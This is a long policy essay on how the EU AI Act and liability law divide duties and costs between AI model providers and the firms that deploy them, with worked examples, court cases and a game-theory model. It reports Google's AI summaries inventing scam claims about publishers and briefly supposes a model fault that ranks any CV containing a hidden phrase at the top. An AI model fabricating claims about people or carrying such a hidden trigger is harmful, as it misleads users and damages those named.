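Suppose a recruitment software firm licenses a language model through an API and uses it to rank job applicants for employers. Under the Act, the firm is a system provider, the employers are deployers, and the system is high-risk. Once the rules apply, the firm will have to check its own compliance before it sells the tool. Of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

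The firm's main tasks fit poorly with what Annex XII guarantees it.

| What the firm must do | What the model provider must describe | What is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Known failures, such as favouring the first CV in a batch |
| Examine its data for bias | Type, origin and preparation of the training data | Results of the provider's own tests for bias |
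| Show that the tool is accurate and robust | Architecture, number of parameters, and format and length of inputs | Results of accuracy tests and of attacks on the model |
| Enable employers to understand and oversee the tool | Instructions and software for connecting the model | Reasons why the model ranks one applicant above another |
| Monitor the tool after selling it | Updated versions of all the above | Advance notice of changes to the model or the provider's filters |

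The requirement in the second row is particularly hard to apply. Under the Act, high-risk systems that involve training a model must be developed using data that meet certain quality criteria. The firm can check the CVs it used for fine-tuning, but it can't examine the vast collection of text the provider used to train the original model. It is unclear how far the criteria extend to that earlier training.

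The written agreement under Article 25 could fill many of the gaps in the last column, because the model provider has to help the firm comply fully with the Act. But the Act doesn't set out the minimum these agreements must include. Its list that includes known failures and access for testing applies to a firm that takes over somebody else's system, not one that builds its own on a licensed model. The AI Office may publish standard contract terms, but using them will be voluntary. Both sides are also required to make the agreement, so a small firm might risk a fine because a much larger supplier refused to negotiate.

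Other facts may be unknown even to the model provider until someone tests for them. The provider has probably never checked whether its model ranks Dutch nurses lower if they have taken a career break, but the firm can test this itself. To look for bias against foreign-sounding names, for example, it could take 400 CVs, make two copies of each, one with a Dutch-sounding name and one with a foreign-sounding name, and have the model choose between them. If names made no difference, the model would choose the Dutch-sounding name about 200 times, and between 180 and 220 times in 95% of such tests. Choosing it 230 times would be good evidence of bias. The firm could run this test without the provider's help, though it might need that help to correct the bias.

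The omnibus made tests on real applicants somewhat easier by widening the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. Employers that deploy a high-risk system can now also use such data, under strict conditions, so a large employer could check the tool on its own applicants.

### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Lawmakers postponed those rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators. They did not change the model provider's duties under Article 53 or the contents of Annex XII.

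| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Documentation for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Articles 25 and 26 for recruitment and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
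| Articles 25 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026 the recruitment firm can demand the Annex XII documentation for a recent closed model, but it can't yet use Article 25 to demand more. The employers that use its tool don't yet have duties under Article 26.

A firm that puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can generally keep selling the same design without complying with these rules until it changes the design significantly. A firm that built its tool on a licensed model may not keep this exemption for long, because it has to replace the model when the provider retires it. It is unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change.

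### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expected providers to have prepared their documentation.

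The AI Office also opened a complaints channel for downstream firms. They can use it if they think a model provider has failed in a duty such as providing technical documentation, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This could help a firm that is too small to bargain, although such a firm might hesitate to complain about a company that can cut off its access to the model.

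The best-known enforcement has concerned duties other than informing deployers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices. In an open letter, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office has therefore begun to enforce the Act, but there is no public sign that it has penalised a provider for telling downstream firms too little.

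National regulators will supervise the recruitment firm and its customers. The AI Office takes over mainly when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. By March 2026, more than six months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their main point of contact. A dispute about whether the tool or the underlying model caused a failure could involve two regulators, one for each company, and both might lack some of the facts.

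### How much providers disclose

Voluntary disclosure seems to be patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness, scored model developers out of 100 on what they disclosed. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models.

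The 2025 edition added new criteria and companies, which makes the fall look more dramatic than it is. The index also measures public disclosure, whereas a provider can give the Annex XII documentation to its customers privately. But IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most of its competitors and stay in business.

A high score wouldn't necessarily help the recruitment firm, because a provider can publish its energy use and copyright policy and still leave out how its model treats CVs. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models describe many failures that Annex XII does not cover. They are often more useful to a downstream firm than the legal minimum, but the provider decides which failures to include.

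### Who should have to know

There are good reasons to give downstream firms substantial duties. The recruitment firm chose to use the model on job applicants, wrote the prompt, and can test the whole tool. A model provider can't assess every use of a general-purpose model, and if it were responsible for all of them, it might forbid the risky ones. Holding the firm responsible for a bad model also gives it an incentive to choose a better one. American law similarly holds carmakers responsible for defective parts from their suppliers.

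But most firms that build on licensed models are smaller than carmakers. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, lists unclear responsibilities and the transfer of liability among the criticisms of how the Act treats the supply chain. A small firm could have to vouch for the accuracy of a model it can't inspect, while a provider that knows of a fault may meet the minimum requirements without disclosing it. An original provider can also avoid the duty to help by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, even if it has good reason to expect customers to ignore those terms.

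This objection is strongest for duties that testing can't fulfil. It is reasonable to make the recruitment firm run the name test, because the firm can use its own CVs and will learn something about the model. It makes much less sense to hold the firm responsible for the quality of training data that only the model provider has seen. The omnibus partly addresses this problem by requiring model providers to cooperate, but the recruitment firm won't benefit until December 2027.

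Model providers have reasons to disclose little. Their training methods and data are valuable to competitors, a detailed account of their filters would help people get around them, and a document sent to thousands of downstream firms is very likely to leak. The Act takes account of these concerns by explicitly protecting trade secrets, both in Article 53 and in the part of Article 25 about taking over somebody else's system.

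These reasons justify withholding how a model was made more than they justify withholding its faults. If the recruitment firm knew that the model favours the first CV in a batch, it could rank the CVs several times in different random orders and average the results, without knowing how the provider trained the model. A competitor would gain little from knowing about the same fault. Some faults are more sensitive, such as reliably ranking a CV at the top if it contains a certain hidden phrase. The provider could tell downstream firms about those in confidence and publish them after fixing the model, as software companies commonly do with security flaws.

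## Who pays when a licensed model causes harm

The EU AI Act's duties are meant to prevent harm. If a licensed model harms someone anyway, each firm in the chain has a reason to argue that another should compensate that person. The injured person's rights come from the law, but the contract between the firms largely determines how much of the compensation each one pays.

### What contracts leave with the deployer

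Suppose the home insurer in the earlier examples pays €1,000 a month for the model behind its claims assistant, and one bad answer costs a policyholder €40,000. In a typical contract for business software, the supplier doesn't promise error-free software and caps what it will pay for the buyer's losses, often at the past year's fees, which would be €12,000 here. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that smaller customers of AI services got standard terms that disclaimed the provider's legal accountability.

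A contract may also include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost if an outsider sues the customer. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. That protection helps a publisher sued over copyright, but not a home insurer whose assistant gave dangerous advice. Providers also forbid certain uses. A deployer that breaks these rules may lose its indemnity, and the provider can argue that the deployer caused the harm.

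A cap on the provider's liability is understandable, because no provider would accept unlimited risk for €12,000 a year. But unless the provider acted deliberately or was grossly negligent, the cap usually applies even if the provider could have prevented the harm far more easily than the deployer.

Deployers can try to pass losses on in the same way. The American bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Those customers are even less able to judge the model than the bank. Such terms bind only people who agree to them, and consumer law may override them.

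### What a deployer can insure

A firm's general liability policy pays if the firm injures someone or damages their property, and a professional liability policy pays for bad advice. Whether they cover a mistake by an AI model depends on the wording. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. However, in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to sell policies, through a start-up called Armilla, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy works only if someone measures the tool's performance at the start, so a deployer that has never tested its model would find it hard to buy one.

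Insurers have a particular reason to be careful with AI, because many of their customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed €20 million in fewer than 1 year in 500. But if all the deployers license one model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in about 1 year in 100. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. The carmakers that Takata supplied had a similar problem when 19 of them needed new inflators at once.

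### Air Canada and Workday

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, and the airline then refused to pay it. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statements, as it was for the rest of its website. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not address whether the chatbot's supplier owed the airline anything.

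The security researcher Bruce Schneier agrees with the result. His *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for the mistakes of the writers it employs. If it weren't liable for an AI model's mistakes, it would have an extra reason to replace the writers with a model. This is a convincing argument for making the deployer compensate outsiders. It doesn't settle how the deployer and the provider should divide the cost, because an employer can train and supervise a writer much more closely than a deployer can train and supervise a licensed model.

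A software vendor may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them when they applied to other companies. In 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of hiring to its software. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and federal disability law, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On procedural grounds, she dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans.

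Workday says that the claims are false, that its software considers only qualifications, and that it tests its products rigorously. In June, the court decided only that the applicants may pursue their claims, not that Workday discriminated.

One allegation is that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. An employer could test for this with pairs of CVs, as in the earlier test for bias against foreign-sounding names. But an applicant sees only a rejection and may not know that the employer used AI, which experts give as one reason there are few such lawsuits.

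### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two German publishing companies to subscription scams. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned statements.

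German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries that had to act only after someone told them of an obvious violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave three reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own content:

- Google's system wrote the summaries in its own words and with its own structure.
- The summaries contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The first source they cited did not even mention the publishers.
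- The publishers could not sue the source websites, which had never made the false claims, so without a claim against Google they would have had no adequate remedy.

Google argued that informed users know they should check what an AI model writes. The court replied that a summary would be much less useful if people had to verify every link. It also found that Google could have compared the summary with its sources but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

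Google made both the model and the product, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The court's remark that Google alone controls the algorithms would not fit a firm that licenses a model, but its point about checking the output would still apply. For example, a home insurer can compare its assistant's answer with the customer's policy even if it knows little about how the provider trained the model.

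The ruling is preliminary, and the publishers lost on two of the statements. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, Google plans to appeal and may cite a Berlin court that soon afterwards treated such summaries as ordinary search results, though in a case with a different background. If the Munich court's view prevails, the liability could be large. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes and calculates that Google could produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because Google doesn't show a summary for every search. Most mistakes also harm nobody, but even a tiny share of them could lead to many lawsuits.

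### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Under these rules, a manufacturer must compensate people for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The new Product Liability Directive applies this to products that firms put on the market from 9 December 2026. Several of its rules matter to firms that license AI models:

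- **Software is a product.** This includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The exception is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business.
- **Component makers are liable too.** If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the component's maker as well as the product's. A component need not be a physical object, so a licensed model probably counts.
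- **Liability is joint.** Someone with a claim against several companies can recover the full amount from any one of them.
- **Updates count.** A manufacturer is liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, while it controls the software. Its control extends to updates from other companies that it has authorised, so a provider's update could make a deployer liable.
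- **The firm that pays can seek a contribution from the others.** This is called recourse, and national law governs it. A firm cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person, but firms can limit what they owe each other.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA points out about AI agents. If the claims assistant refuses a valid claim, the customer will have to rely on the insurance contract.

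A deployer is probably a manufacturer under the Directive if it supplies an AI product to customers under its own name, but a firm that uses AI only internally is not. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. The adviser doesn't become a manufacturer, but is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules.

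EU countries have until 9 December to put the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reports. An EU directive generally doesn't create obligations between private parties until a country has put it into law. An Austrian customer might therefore have to rely on the old rules for a while, although courts must interpret those in line with the Directive as far as they can.

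### A claim for an electric shock

Suppose the home insurer launches its claims assistant in Germany in 2027, as an app under its own name. A customer with a flooded kitchen asks whether it is safe to switch the power back on. The assistant answers yes, and the customer gets an electric shock that causes €40,000 in medical costs and lost income. Switching the power on also destroys a private laptop worth €800. The assistant then wrongly rejects the customer's €6,000 claim for the kitchen.

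The customer can claim €40,800 under the new law. The €6,000 is a matter for the insurance contract.

The customer has to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. This is hard to prove from outside the company, but if the claim is plausible, a court can order the insurer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the insurer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely.

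The insurer might argue that it only gave wrong information and did not sell a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed harmful health advice. The new Directive also excludes information as such. The customer could reply that the app is software that produced the answer, and that giving safe answers is part of its purpose. Courts have not yet settled this question, which matters for every product whose main output is text.

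If the customer wins, the insurer can't defend itself by saying it didn't understand the model. The Directive provides a defence where the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but one firm's ignorance isn't enough.

The customer could also sue the model's provider, but would probably choose the insurer, whose name is on the app. After paying €40,800, the insurer can seek a contribution from the provider. The provider has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the insurer's instructions, so it will blame the prompt, the filters or the documents the app retrieved. To rebut this, the insurer has to rerun the conversation from its records, as it did with the flood claim. An insurer that can't do this may end up paying for the provider's mistake.

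Suppose the insurer does it well, and a court finds the provider responsible for 60% of the loss, or €24,480. If the contract caps the provider's liability at €12,000 and German law upholds the cap, the insurer bears the remaining €28,800. Carmakers also bore most of the cost of Takata's recalls, but Takata was bankrupt. The home insurer would have agreed in advance to bear this loss, perhaps without noticing.

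### The gap that lawmakers disagree about

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including some that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain.

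Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Members of Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. The Product Liability Directive already covers both the charger and AI software that injures someone, so the stronger case for new rules concerns people who lose money or a job because of a model.

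### The American proposals of autumn 2026

The United States has no federal law dividing liability for an AI model between its provider and its deployer. In October 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

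In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that legal experts doubt this approach. Existing laws on cybersecurity and product liability may be too weak, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be or who pays for the damage an agent does. A model's behaviour also depends on both its developer and the firm that deploys it. Relying on existing law therefore leaves deployers to learn from lawsuits what they are liable for.

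Several senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their proposal would cover users of these models as well as their makers, so deployers might also be liable.

Another idea is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. In many places, for example, a tiger's owner is strictly liable for any injuries the tiger causes. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports that support for applying this rule to AI developers has grown after several incidents with AI agents, but raises three objections.

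One reason strict liability might not work is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model could cause €100 billion in damage and its developer is worth €5 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer far too little reason to prevent the damage. Takata, for example, paid only a fraction of what its airbags cost others.

Strict liability for developers could also discourage open-source AI. A company that gives away a model's weights earns nothing directly from the firms that use them, can't see what those firms build, and can't withdraw the model after a mistake. Supporters of strict liability might answer that a developer should consider this before it releases a dangerous model. But the rule could also discourage the release of harmless models if courts can't easily tell them from dangerous ones.

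The last objection is that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. A provider that has to pay for harm caused by a hospital's or an insurer's product may prefer to build the product itself, to control the prompt, the filters and the tests. This could make some products safer, since one company would understand both the model and the system around it. It would also put some deployers out of business and concentrate the industry.

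### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI, who that is depends on what went wrong.

Suppose a fault in a model costs each of 500 deployers €10,000 a year, or €5 million in total. The provider could repair the model for €1 million, or each deployer could install a filter for €6,000, for a total of €3 million. If the deployers bear the losses, each will sensibly buy the filter, and together they will spend three times what the repair would have cost. The provider will repair the model if it bears the losses instead.

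Deployers could in theory jointly pay the provider to repair the model, but they would first have to find each other and discover that their problems had the same cause. The carmakers that bought Takata's inflators took more than ten years to do that.

The home insurer's privacy filter deletes dates, which causes the assistant to apply the wrong policy. The insurer can correct this in an afternoon. The provider would have to inspect every customer's system to find such mistakes, so the insurer should pay for them.

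Many failures, like the shock from the flooded kitchen, have causes on both sides. Making one firm pay for everything gives the other too little reason to be careful. Courts could instead divide the loss according to what each firm could have done to prevent it, but only if someone can establish the cause. The firm with the most relevant evidence may prefer that the cause remain unknown.

### How a rule for deployers can lower safety

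Rules that apply only to deployers can have another effect, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied with game theory. They imagine a regulator, a provider and a deployer, who move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both.
2. The provider decides how safe to make its model.
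3. The deployer decides how much safer to make the finished product. It can add safety but not remove any.
4. The two firms share the revenue.

Each firm wants to maximise its own profit and can predict what the other will do. If either gives up, both earn nothing. The full model also includes performance, but the simplest version has only safety. If β₀ is the safety of the provider's model and β₁ is the safety of the finished product, the profits are

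provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each extra step costs more than the last.

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.19.

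Then the regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.4 from the deployer, which the product already exceeds. If the provider now does no safety work, the deployer must raise safety from 0 to 0.4 by itself, which costs 0.16. Its half of the revenue is 0.2, so it still makes a profit of 0.04 and stays in the market. The provider gets 0.2 without spending anything on safety, which is slightly more than it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

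Without the rule, this would not have been worthwhile for the provider. The deployer would have added only 0.25, and the provider's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. The rule lets the provider rely on the deployer to do the rest.

| Rule | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
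| Product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product at least 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model at least 0.5, product at least 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Each firm wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so. A requirement on both firms makes that promise credible.

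### When the result fails

In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, though the provider still leaves most of the work to the deployer. At 0.6 the deployer makes no profit, and above 2 neither firm would make the product.

Laufer and colleagues show that the effect can't occur if the minimum is higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway, or if the rule applies only to the provider. It also can't occur if the firms would have invested nothing in safety without a rule, because they then have no effort to withdraw. But Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are of this type and both firms would have invested in safety and performance, some weak rule for deployers always backfires. In their simulations, letting the firms negotiate how to split the revenue did not prevent this.

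The formulas suggest that the effect persists even when deployers are bad at safety work, though one might expect the provider to stop leaving it to them. If safety costs the deployer four times as much, the product's safety without a rule is about 0.31. Requiring a minimum of 0.2 lowers it to 0.2, because the provider does just enough to keep the deployer in business.

The model leaves out competition. A provider that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival, if customers could tell. The model also treats safety as a single quantity to which either firm can contribute. In practice, some faults can be fixed only in the AI model itself. A rule that covered those faults would force the provider to repair them or lose the sale, while a rule limited to what deployers can test would not cover them.

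There is no evidence yet that a real provider has reacted this way. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes. The 2011 American guidance that told banks to validate the models they bought applied only to deployers. But banks are only some of a large AI provider's customers, so the provider would be unlikely to make its model less safe for everyone just because banks had to check it.

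The Product Liability Directive comes closer to the last row of the table, because an injured person can sue the provider as well as the deployer. But a contract between the two companies can undo much of this effect. If customers usually sue the deployer and the contract caps the provider's contribution at a year's fees, the provider bears little of the cost and has less reason to prevent the harm. Lawmakers could forbid such caps when a defect in the model caused the injury. Providers would then probably charge more, and firms that use a model only to tidy up meeting notes would help pay for the risks of firms that use it to advise people with flooded kitchens.
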